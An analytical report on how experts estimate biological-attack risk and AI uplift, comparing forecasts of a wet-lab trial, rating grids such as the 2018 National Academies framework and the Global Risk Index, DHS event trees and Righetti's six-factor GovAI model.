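For its next survey, the institute asked 77 people to forecast the results of an uplift trial. In mid-2025 Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Before the results were in, the forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects.

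| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to help a great deal, but the trial found no significant difference between the groups. If the groups were about the same size, the typical forecast amounted to about nine people succeeding without AI and about 21 with it. Five succeeded without AI, a shortfall that chance could explain. Four succeeded with AI, which is much too far below the forecast to be explained by chance.

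Virologists made the worst forecasts although they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. Parry and colleagues are cautious about the ranking because the groups were small and no comparison between them reached statistical significance, though the same order appeared in more than three quarters of their resampled datasets. The ranking is a reason to include experienced forecasters on a panel, but virologists are still needed to explain what the tasks involve.

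The two surveys erred in opposite directions. One panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and the other expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did. Because the panels were different, the same people may not have made both errors. Still, nobody can correct such forecasts by assuming that experts are generally alarmist or generally complacent.

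Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. A small change is reasonable, since the trial did not measure intent and the question covered accidents as well as attacks. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably. As in a Delphi study, some of that convergence may have come from seeing the group's answers, and the study's design cannot separate this from the effect of the trial.

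The first answers in this second survey also cast some doubt on the earlier conditional estimate. The 2025 panel had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the written test. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the new panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. The new panel had a different mix of people and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and its members may have assumed that safeguards would work. Even so, the comparison suggests that experts may not raise their risk estimates when a result arrives, even if they agreed in advance that it would be alarming.

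A panel's median can also hide wide disagreement. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The experts and forecasters who checked Righetti's model arrived at medians close to his, but there is no outbreak record to check their estimates or his against.

Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% at first and 0.10% after the results. Their accuracy on the trial may not make their outbreak estimates more reliable, because judging how novices perform with and without AI covers only one part of the risk, and no one has tested whether that skill extends to predicting attacks or accidents. Their judgment about AI will be easier to test again. After seeing the results,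 the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Repeating the eight-week trial could test the 2026 forecast within months.

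## Rating grids that score capability against feasibility

A rating grid is a table in which experts rate each technology on several factors, using ordered categories such as low, medium and high. Some factors usually describe the harm that someone could do with the technology, and others describe how feasible that harm would be. The grid lets experts record comparisons when they cannot defend a probability, since they may still be sure that one technology would be easier to misuse than another.

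### How experts build a grid

The organisers choose the factors and define the levels for each one, ideally with a description, so that two raters mean the same thing by "medium". Experts then score each technology on every factor. Finally, someone combines the scores into a rank, and the rule they use can matter as much as the scores.

Suppose experts rate two technologies from 1 to 3 for harm and for ease of misuse. The first gets 3 for harm and 1 for ease, and the second gets 2 for both. With these same ratings, adding the scores produces a tie at 4, multiplying them puts the second technology ahead by 4 to 3, and ranking by the highest single score puts the first ahead. Adding and multiplying also treat the scores as amounts, although they only give an order, and the step from 1 to 2 may represent a much smaller or larger difference than the step from 2 to 3.

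### The 2018 framework for synthetic biology

The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies to develop a framework for judging synthetic biology and then apply it. The committee first published an interim version. According to the Academies' announcement, *New report proposes framework to identify vulnerabilities posed by synthetic biology*, it covered technologies and applications such as genome editing and sorted factors into two broad categories, malicious use and mitigation.

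By the final report, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), the committee had decided to rate capabilities instead. It reasoned that a technology poses no inherent harm and that someone would generally need several technologies together to do anything of concern. The final framework has four factors:

- **Usability of the technology** covers how easy the tools are to use, how fast they are improving, what barriers remain, and whether other technologies make them more powerful.
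- **Usability as a weapon** covers production and delivery, the number of people harmed and the severity of the harm, and how predictable the results would be.
- **Requirements of actors** covers the expertise, resources and size of organisation that an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation** covers how well defenders could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it to the people responsible and limit the damage.

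Concern rises with the first two factors and falls with the other two. If an attack requires a large organisation, for example, fewer people can attempt it and the authorities are more likely to notice.

The committee members compared the capabilities on one factor at a time. They placed one capability on a line from low to high, discussed where the next belonged in relation to it, and continued until every capability was on the line. They used a wider bar for a capability when they were less certain about it or when it covered a wider range of cases. They then divided the line into five levels. They gave the levels no numbers and the factors no weights, and they did not try to make "medium" on one factor equivalent to "medium" on another.

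The ratings for one capability spanned a very wide range on some factors because it covered such different organisms, so the committee split it in two. One half ended up in the group of highest concern and the other only one step above the bottom. If the committee had left the capability whole, a single middling score might have hidden both results. The ranking therefore depends partly on how broadly the assessors define each capability.

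The committee considered all the factors together when it made the overall ranking, and stated that the ranking could not be calculated from the factor ratings alone. Denton gives the example of a capability in the group of highest concern that was rated medium for usability as a weapon and for the requirements of actors, medium-high for usability of the technology, and high for concern about mitigation. The committee put it in the top group because its novelty would make it hard to defend against. A reader could not have predicted from the four ratings that this consideration would outweigh the two medium ones.

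The committee ranked the use of gene drives in humans lowest in level of concern. A gene drive is a genetic element designed to spread a change through a population as parents pass it to their offspring. The committee saw minimal cause for concern because a harmful trait would need generations of human reproduction to spread. This reasoning is easy to check, and faster laboratory work would not weaken it, but it applies only to people. Denton points out that the study did not cover gene drives in plants, animals or insects, which could also affect human health.

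The ranking is relative. Even if all the capabilities were nearly harmless, one would still rank highest, so "highest relative concern" does not mean that an attack is likely. Adding a new capability could also require the assessors to re-rank the existing ones. As an alternative, the committee suggested that future users score the highest capability on each factor 100 and the lowest 0, and place the rest between them. That would show how far apart the capabilities are, but the scores would still be relative.

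The committee did not assess what actual groups intend or can do, because this would probably have required classified information. Like earlier bioterrorism assessments, the grid therefore contains little information about how likely an attempt is. The committee also gathered little data on US defences, and it called its mitigation ratings illustrative.

Some of the factors also overlap. A technology that is easy to use requires less expertise, so a simple sum would count nearly the same fact twice. The committee acknowledged this overlap, which was one reason it did not attempt numerical scales. Members who weigh all the factors together can allow for the overlap, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

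Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* reported that committee members hoped defence and health agencies would adopt the framework. The Academies' 2025 committee on AI and biology later used part of the framework.

### Tucker's framework, which adds governability

The 2018 framework draws partly on *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, a 2012 book edited by Jonathan Tucker. The book presents a "decision framework" for assessing the security risks of emerging technologies and choosing policies to manage them.

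Tucker's framework has two main scales, risk of misuse and governability. The risk of misuse depends on how accessible the technology is, how easily it could be misused, how much harm could follow and how soon. Governability is how far governments and institutions could control the technology. Equipment is generally easier to control than information, and control becomes harder as a technology spreads to more countries. *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, the Arms Control Association's review of Tucker's book, also links concern about misuse to the extensive global spread of scientific knowledge.

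Rating ease of misuse separately from ease of governance helps a government decide whether to impose controls. Controls are worth considering when a technology is easy to misuse and easy to govern, but if it is hard to govern, they might burden honest researchers while stopping almost no one who intends misuse.

Potential for mitigation is the 2018 factor closest to governability. The two overlap where laws restrict access to a technology, but mitigation also includes disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital care, which can help even if all controls have failed. A technology that nobody can govern could therefore still cause little concern under this factor if doctors can treat the resulting disease.

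Tucker had specialists apply the framework to fourteen cases in their own fields. They knew their technologies well, but one specialist's "medium" could be another's "high". The 2018 committee reduced this problem by discussing every capability together and placing them all on the same line.

### How a grid can put threats in the wrong order

The most common rating grid is the risk matrix, which has one scale for likelihood and one for severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists terrorism risk analysis among its popular uses and notes that little research has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. His mathematical analysis centers on whether a matrix ranks risks in the same order as their expected loss, which is probability times harm.

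To see the fault, suppose probability and harm both run from 0 to 1, and any value above 0.5 counts as high.

| | Probability | Harm | Grid scores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High, high | 0.26 |
| Threat B | 0.49 | 0.99 | Low, high | 0.49 |

The grid ranks A above B, although B has almost twice the expected loss. A's probability is just above the cut-off and B's is just below it, so A gets the higher rating. B would do much more harm, but this doesn't affect the ranking because both harm values are above the cut-off for harm.

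This grid reliably ranks a threat that scores high on both scales above one that scores low on both, because the first always has an expected loss above 0.25 and the second always has one below 0.25. Comparisons involving a threat with one high and one low score are unreliable, because its expected loss can be anything from almost zero to almost 0.5.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's result on when a matrix agrees with the numerical ranking. One requirement is that no top-priority cell shares an edge with a bottom-priority cell. Two threats just on either side of such an edge differ little on one scale, so the lower-rated threat can be worse if its value on the other scale is higher.

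Adding levels makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. With five equal levels, a threat with probability 0.61 and harm 0.61 scores 4 and 4, while one with probability 0.59 and harm 0.79 scores 3 and 4. Their expected losses are 0.37 and 0.47, so the grid still ranks the threat with the smaller expected loss higher.

Cox criticizes these grids most harshly for cases where more harmful events are less likely. Suppose that the probability and harm of every threat add up to 0.75, and that the cut-offs are again at 0.5. The threats that score low on both scales have expected losses between 0.125 and 0.14. All the others score high on one scale, so a decision-maker who follows the grid will put them first, even though their expected losses are below 0.125. Biological attacks may well follow a similar pattern, since a small poisoning is presumably easier to carry out than an epidemic.

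Official standards can also produce such reversals. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard puts two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. The 2021 paper favours replacing matrices with numerical models that break an attack into steps.

The 2018 framework has no fixed rule for turning ratings into a rank, so it does not have exactly this fault. A committee member could point out during the final discussion that a capability just below a cut-off would do far more harm than one just above it. Whether the committee caught every such case depended on who took part in that discussion.

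### The case for using grids anyway

Defenders of grids reply that the numbers in a better model would often be invented. Nobody who studies biological attacks can tell a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.51, so assessors lack the knowledge that Cox's comparison requires. A grid at least makes a group discuss the same factors for every item, and some practitioners value the discussion more than the rating. The 2018 committee likewise found that experts agreed more easily when the levels had no numerical meaning, and it saw no loss of value because all the judgments were relative.

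The reply is convincing when a group uses a grid to structure its discussion, but weaker when an agency uses the resulting levels to set priorities. An agency dividing a budget would want to know whether the first threat is twice or a hundred times as serious as the second, and a ranking alone doesn't show this. In the example, experts might well be able to see that B would do about twice as much harm as A, but the grid doesn't record this. They could record it without false precision by giving a rough range on each scale. The 2018 committee did this with bars of varying width, at least in relative terms, but then reduced the bars to five levels.

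### The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, applied a grid to AI models that work on biological data. Their Global Risk Index covers eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team narrowed the 1,131 tools it found to 57 finalists. The team assessed each finalist's capabilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability, and combined these assessments into a composite score.

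RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. Zakaria's presentation recommends no immediate action on the other 29. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source, so anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it even if the developer withdrew it.

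*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, states that 23% of top biological tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. The second figure is eight tools out of 13, so one different rating would change it by several percentage points. Both percentages describe a selected group of advanced tools, not biological AI in general.

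A composite score can also hide the reason for a rating. A modest tool that anybody can download and a powerful one that few people can run could receive similar scores, although they call for different responses. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools were finalists. There is a good security reason not to publish a list of the most dangerous tools, but it means that a scientist who knows one of them cannot check its rating. The 2018 committee, by contrast, published its ratings of broad capabilities with the reasons for them.

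In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue that assessments based on published literature and consultation are an effective and feasible alternative to direct tests of a model's performance. Speed is a strong reason to begin this way when there are more than a thousand tools. But what developers publish about a tool may not match what it can do when someone else uses it. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, and a red rating is a better reason to test a tool than to restrict it.

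Like the older grids, the index combines what a technology could do with how easily people could get and use it. But neither Zakaria's presentation nor RAND's project page mentions Tucker's framework, the 2018 framework or any other predecessor, so these sources don't document any reuse. Tucker and the index both use a technology's maturity, but Tucker considers it when judging whether anyone can govern the technology, while the index includes it in the risk score.

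The index returned to rating tools one at a time, an approach that the 2018 committee had abandoned. Several tools together may enable something that none of them could do alone. Zakaria recognises this problem, warning that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries and that connecting a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system could lower the barriers to misuse. Rating individual tools has a practical advantage, because a developer can add safeguards to a tool but not to a "capability". The ratings would still need a separate check on combinations.

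Rating grids also go out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 finalist tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it says builds on the index's approach. This is documented reuse, but of a very recent method. RAND plans to automate the search for new tools and have a language model read technical descriptions and help with a first screening before experts review the results. Experts may never see a dangerous tool that the screening misses, so RAND would need to check a sample of the tools it screens out. The observatory will also include a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, though RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

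A separate RAND scoring tool from February 2026 is closer to a traditional risk matrix. Think Tank Weekly describes one axis as the severity of the outcome and the other as the technical capability an actor would need. If the most severe outcomes also require the most skill, they will tend to be the least likely, which is the pattern in which Cox found that matrices perform worst.

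## Event trees and other models that multiply probabilities

An event tree produces a number, usually expected deaths, so in principle it can show how far apart threats are, whereas a rating grid only ranks them. The tree starts from an event, such as a group's decision to prepare an attack, and splits at each later step into branches, each with a probability. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), a critique of Homeland Security's model by a retired professor of operations research, describes starting at the root and picking a branch at random at each junction until the path ends in some amount of harm.

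Each complete path is called a scenario. Its probability is the product of the branch probabilities along it, and its contribution to the risk is that probability times the harm. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of passing the first step, a 20% chance of passing the second if it passed the first, and would then kill 100 people. This scenario adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 expected deaths, and the analyst sums these contributions over all scenarios. The second probability must be conditional on passing the first step, because people who get past one hard step are probably more skilled than average and so more likely to pass the next.

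### From reactor accidents to terrorist attacks

The method comes from nuclear engineering. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their rate by counting, so engineers estimate how often individual parts fail and combine the figures. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), a 1975 US reactor study known as the Rasmussen Report laid the foundations for it, and Homeland Security based its assessment on two later Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports.

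Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor, presented the approach to the National Research Council committee in August 2006. In his slides, which DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the committee, he recommended the method for rare events with severe consequences and too little data for ordinary statistics. He called the step from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward". The committee later disagreed, mainly because terrorists, unlike reactor parts, look for the weakest point in a system's defenses.

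### The Homeland Security model of 2006

The model covered 28 biological agents and 17 stages, from the decision to begin an attack to its detection. At 12 stages the branches stood for the attackers' choices, and at the other five the authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attackers. The analysts ran a separate tree for each agent and combined the results.

The National Research Council committee calculated that the model needed at least 5,448 different probabilities for each agent, which could in theory generate about 350 million paths. Many paths ended early because the attackers failed or the authorities caught them. The department's report listed 1,184 scenarios for one agent and 192,928 for the agent with the largest tree. Battelle's slides give more than 35 million for a single agent, apparently counted in a different way. Outsiders therefore had trouble establishing even the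 size of the model.

The probabilities came from specialists, most of them Battelle's own. They could not realistically have supplied every number separately, because the choice of agent alone involved 32 junctions with 28 branches each, or 896 probabilities. Washburn found that the analysts instead asked for one preference figure per agent and rescaled it to fit each junction. Battelle then combined intelligence specialists' rankings with its own score for each agent's properties, raising the rankings to the power 0.6 and the score to the power 0.4 and multiplying the results. Washburn objected that a specialist who had already considered those properties would not know whether to allow for the later adjustment.

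This shortcut strongly affected the results. According to the committee, the three most likely agents accounted for 80% of the probability of selection. An agent could therefore rank high because it was dangerous or because a few people thought terrorists would want it, and the published ranking did not separate these reasons. The committee suggested printing the selection probabilities beside the results.

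The specialists also gave a range for each probability. A computer drew one value from each range to make a complete tree, calculated the expected deaths, and repeated this 500 times. The report showed the average and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each agent.

The committee considered the sampling unnecessary, because the average depends only on the averages of the inputs. Suppose the first step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, and the second step's is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. If the two vary independently, the four possible products are 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28, which average 0.18. Multiplying the two averages, 0.3 × 0.6, also gives 0.18.

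In its review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) answered that without the ranges leaders would have accepted a simple list from 1 to 28 as sound. That is a good reason to show uncertainty, but not to sample thousands of inputs just to get an average. Washburn pointed out that the ranges were also too narrow for a reader worried about a rare catastrophe, because they covered the specialists' uncertainty about the probabilities but not how much the harm could vary from one attack to the next.

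### How scaling hid the size of the risk

Before publishing the results, the analysts divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so that the averages added up to 1. The published results therefore showed how the agents compared with one another, but not how large the risks were. For example, if two agents have risks of 10 and 90 expected deaths, the scaled results are 0.1 and 0.9, and they are the same if the risks are 1,000 and 9,000.

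In the committee's example, a cheap alarm and a fast response cut the expected harm from every agent to a third of its previous level, but none of the scaled results in the report would change. An official who judged the programme by those results would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

DHS replied that its customers wanted relative risk, and that an official of the White House Homeland Security Council had told the committee so. Relative figures are enough for some decisions, such as which of two equally expensive medicines to develop first, but they cannot show whether either medicine is worth its cost. DHS also quoted the passage in its report that explained the procedure, but that passage described the division without giving the total, which a reader would need to undo the scaling. DHS called removing the scaling a "push of a button" change. If so, it could have given its customers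 both versions.

Caution about absolute figures is reasonable. The National Research Council committee did not think anyone could predict precise levels either, but it wanted decision-makers to have some sense of the magnitude.

Scaling can also conceal mistakes. The committee found an error in the formula for the number of attacks a group would complete before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack had a 90% chance of getting through, the right answer was 10, but the formula gave 1.25. DHS accepted that the formula was wrong but said the effect was smaller, changing absolute risk by a factor of two and the scaled results not at all. Such an error cancels out completely only if it multiplies every agent's risk by the same amount, and in that case readers could not detect it from the scaled results.

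### An attacker who can change plans

The committee objected mainly to the use of fixed probabilities, supplied in advance by specialists, for the 12 stages at which attackers make choices. If researchers discovered that an agent was far more harmful than previously thought, the estimated deaths would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would not. The committee argued that an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

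Suppose attackers have two routes, which succeed with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, and choose them equally often. Their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.35. The government can either harden the first route, cutting its probability of success to 0.1, or close the second completely.

| How the attackers choose | No new defence | First route hardened to 0.1 | Second route closed |
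|---|---|---|---|
| Each route half the time, whatever the defences | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always the route with the best chance | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The best route three times in four | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

When the model fixes the attacker's choices, hardening the first route seems to cut the risk by 0.15. But an attacker who always picks the best route would move to the second, so the risk would fall by only 0.10. More worryingly, fixed choices make the two defences look equally good, even though closing the second route achieves nothing against an attacker who was never going to use it.

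Parnell and colleagues, five members of the committee, used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the same objection. They argued that specialists would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing than the first because an event tree adds up all its paths, so a large total risk can consist of thousands of individually unlikely plans. By the committee's own account, a typical path in the 2006 model had a probability of around one in ten billion, and users were supposed to look at the sum. The analogy does show that a path's low probability is a poor reason to leave it undefended, especially if attackers can see that it is undefended.

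The committee proposed three alternatives. One treats both sides' decisions as choices and everything else as chance. In another, the government invests first, the attackers observe the investment and respond, and the government then uses what it bought to limit the damage. The third is a game-theory model in which the consequences vary at random. In all three, the analyst specifies what the attackers want and calculates what they would do.

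The committee unanimously concluded that nobody should use the 2006 model to make decisions until the department had corrected it. But it credited the department with setting out the structure of an attack, and Washburn called the work "a remarkable accomplishment" given the time available. The committee finished deliberating before the 2008 assessment came out, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in that assessment would alter the committee's conclusion.

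### The department's reply and the defence of event trees

DHS objected that the committee had reversed itself, since its interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The department also said the committee had criticised the wrong disease-spread model, one proposed for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used a model of that type for only the six contagious agents. If DHS is right about this, the committee's complaint about excessive detail in that part of the assessment is weaker, but the argument about attackers is unaffected.

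In reply to that argument, the department said that the intelligence specialists had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It argued that an attacker who always finds the most harmful plan is a worst case, because even the US government, with its advanced models, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would do, and the department said no such data existed.

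The department is right about the worst case. The committee itself said its approach would produce a conservative estimate, meaning one that errs towards overstating risk. But the problem arises even when the attackers are imperfectly informed. In the last row of the table, they misjudge the routes a quarter of the time, and hardening the first route is still clearly better than closing the second.

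Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a university centre on the economics of terrorism, defended event trees in a technical note that DHS commissioned in 2008. They argued that all probabilities depend on what people know at the time, so specialists can give probabilities based on current defences and intentions. They considered relative judgments easier than absolute ones, since many people who could not put a number on the probability of a radiological attack would still say it was more likely than a nuclear one. They wanted other methods, including game theory, to be used alongside event trees. Ezell and colleagues defended event trees again in a 2010 journal article, which Righetti cites.

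Their note also accepts that analysts must reassess the probabilities once a government introduces new defences, which settles much of the dispute. A tree with fixed choices can describe the risk under present defences if the specialists understand the attackers well. It cannot show how much a new defence would help unless the specialists estimate the probabilities again with that defence in mind. The 2006 model was supposed to guide spending on defences, but it used thousands of probabilities per agent, so repeating the estimates for every proposal was hardly practical.

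Ezell and von Winterfeldt also consulted seven prominent risk analysts. Five agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two had reservations and wanted event trees supplemented with other methods. This is good evidence that the committee's broadest criticisms of event trees went further than most experts would. It is weak evidence about the 2006 model, which the seven may not have known.

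### Relative risk with a known reference

In its 2016 analysis of gain-of-function research, Gryphon Scientific was short of a different kind of data, reliable figures on how often laboratory workers make particular mistakes. An analyst needs these figures to estimate the absolute chance that a laboratory accident starts an epidemic. Gryphon therefore relied heavily on comparisons, estimating how much riskier work with a modified strain would be than the same work with a natural one.

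A model that multiplies probabilities can compare two risks even when an important probability is unknown, provided it is the same for both. Suppose an escaped natural strain would start an epidemic 1% of the time and an escaped modified strain 2% of the time. If both are equally likely to escape, the modified strain is twice as likely to start an epidemic, whatever the chance of escape, because that chance appears in both products and cancels out.

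Gryphon's ratios and Homeland Security's scaled results are both relative, but Gryphon's are easier to use because the reference is a natural strain that laboratories already handle under familiar rules. This gives a reader some idea of the starting point. Homeland Security compared each agent with a total that it did not publish. Even a good ratio, like a ranking, does not give the absolute size of the risk.

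The cancellation also fails if the missing number differs between the two cases. Workers might take more care with a strain they know is dangerous, which would make the ratio too high. For theft, the ratio would probably be too low, because a thief who knew about both strains might prefer the modified one. The intelligent-adversary problem therefore affects ratios as well as absolute figures.

### GovAI's six-parameter model

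Righetti returned to absolute figures in his 2025 model for GovAI. It covers one narrow case, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Six quantities multiply to give the expected deaths per year:

people with the education and money × share who could do the laboratory work × share who would succeed outside a laboratory test × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

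Righetti cites JASON's 2009 report on rare events, the 2018 academy report on synthetic biology and a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson for the model's structure, but not Homeland Security's tree. He rates the evidence high for the number of people, which comes mostly from education and wealth statistics, and for deaths, where he could use research into natural pandemics. He rates it medium for success outside the laboratory and low for the other three quantities.

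He had no direct evidence of how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, so he estimated it from terrorist case histories and a forecasting survey, and used data on diets, new year's resolutions and gym membership as a check. He settled on the rule that roughly half of those still trying give up each time the length of the effort doubles. Of the people who put in at least a month, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If this is roughly right, an AI system that helped only very patient beginners would change little, because few people are that patient.

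Righetti puts the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further AI help. His published inputs allow anyone to check the calculation:

| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work | Operational figure | Would try in a year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.0060 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 33% | 0.03 per million | 0.0020 |
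| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 33% | 0.01 per million | 0.0007 |

The products add up to 0.0087 attacks a year. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.17%. The published result of 0.15% comes from a simulation over ranges, and the inputs in the table are rounded, which may explain the small difference.

The calculation above treats the 67% and 33% in the fourth column as the shares who get through, but Righetti's summary table labels them as the shares who "would still be caught or stopped". If the label is right, 33% of the PhDs and 67% of each of the other two groups get through. The total is still about 0.17%, because the lower figure for the PhDs happens to offset the higher figures for the others, so we can't use the baseline to tell which reading is correct.

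The AI scenario gives a better indication of how to read the disputed figures. It assumes that AI could help an additional 10% of science graduates succeed in Righetti's hypothetical virology trial, and could help people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. The shares who could do the laboratory work rise to 40%, 11% and 1%, and the share who would try doubles in the two groups without PhDs. Righetti's published result is 1.05% a year. The rounded inputs give 1.4% if the disputed figures are the shares who get through, and 2.4% if they are the shares who are caught. The first is closer, and Righetti elsewhere calls this quantity the "operational success rate", so the label in the summary table is probably wrong.

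The label barely changes the baseline total, but it changes which group a government would be advised to watch. If the figures are the shares who get through, PhDs account for about 70% of the baseline risk. If they are the shares who are caught, PhDs account for only about 36%, and science graduates account for the largest part.

Part of the increase depends on motivation. If AI made people more capable but no more willing to try, the rounded inputs would give 0.8% instead of 1.4%. That difference rests on judgment, regardless of what a laboratory trial finds. The summary table shows no direct effect of better planning on success, because the operational figures are the same in both scenarios. The second ability, attack planning, would presumably affect those figures.

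Righetti's 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% (range 0.01% to 1%) for the baseline and 0.6% (range 0.1% to 3.3%) for the AI scenario. Righetti's estimates imply a sevenfold increase and the reviewers' a sixfold one. As in Gryphon's analysis, the ratio is likely to be more reliable than either probability. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, for instance, is the same in both scenarios, so an error in it changes both results by the same proportion. For this reason, the overlap between the intervals does not mean that the increase could easily be zero.

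Righetti's baseline estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000, may be a median, since his chart of annual deaths marks the 50th percentile. If so, it is probably well below the mean, which is what "expected" usually refers to in a risk calculation. If the distribution is lognormal, a common skewed shape, this interval implies a mean of about 8,000. Homeland Security's model ranked agents by the mean.

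### Faults that remain in the shorter model

Righetti's model avoids several of the faults that the committee found in 2008. It uses six quantities for three groups of people instead of thousands of probabilities, and a wide range for deaths instead of a detailed simulation of each disease. It gives results in absolute terms. A web version lets readers substitute their own numbers, which users of the 2006 model could not easily do. Outsiders can also see the model's inputs, and could not have found the doubtful label otherwise.

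Even a short model can be far off if its weakest inputs are wrong. If each of the three quantities with poor evidence were three times too high, the result would be 27 times too high. Review by outside specialists makes the result less dependent on one person's guess, but earlier forecasts show that specialists can agree and still be wrong.

The attacker's decision also remains an input. Between the two scenarios, Righetti changes the share who would try, much as Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended, but he supplies the new figure himself. The model does not calculate how people would respond to AI or to a new safeguard. It also covers only one kind of attack, so it cannot show attackers switching to or from another. Righetti recognises that they might switch, and suggests that many would abandon biology because conventional explosives are easier.

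A model of one route can err in either direction if attackers switch between routes. In the two-route example, suppose AI raises the first route's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4, while the second's stays at 0.3. If attackers always divide equally between the routes, the risk from the first rises from 0.05 to 0.20. If they pick the best route, they all switch from the second to the first, and the first route's risk rises from zero to 0.4. The total risk rises by only 0.1, because these attackers already had a route that worked 30% of the time. A model of the first route alone that assumed a fixed, equal split would therefore understate the rise in successful biological attacks and overstate the rise in successful attacks of all kinds. Doubling the share who would try partly allows for this switching, but whether that is too much or too little depends on what else the attackers could have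 done.

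## Histories of weapons programmes and the critique of technology-centred intelligence

Righetti's model requires a figure for the share of people who could do the laboratory work, and he rated his evidence for it as low. Past weapons programmes offer some evidence, because most had money, equipment and written instructions and still achieved less than their leaders wanted. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes at US universities, have used these histories to argue that American threat assessments focus too much on technology and too little on the people and organisations that must make it work. They recommend sociotechnical analysis, which studies people, organisations and working conditions together with the technology.

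### Rival views of how biotechnology develops

Vogel has a doctorate in biological chemistry but works in science and technology studies, a social science that examines how scientists and engineers work in practice. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) covers the Soviet Union's development of an anthrax weapon, two experiments in synthetic genomics (building genetic material from chemical parts) and the mobile weapons laboratories that US intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*, she thinks most US analysts see biotechnology as a revolution, concentrate on its products and future, neglect its past, and assume that technology itself drives events.

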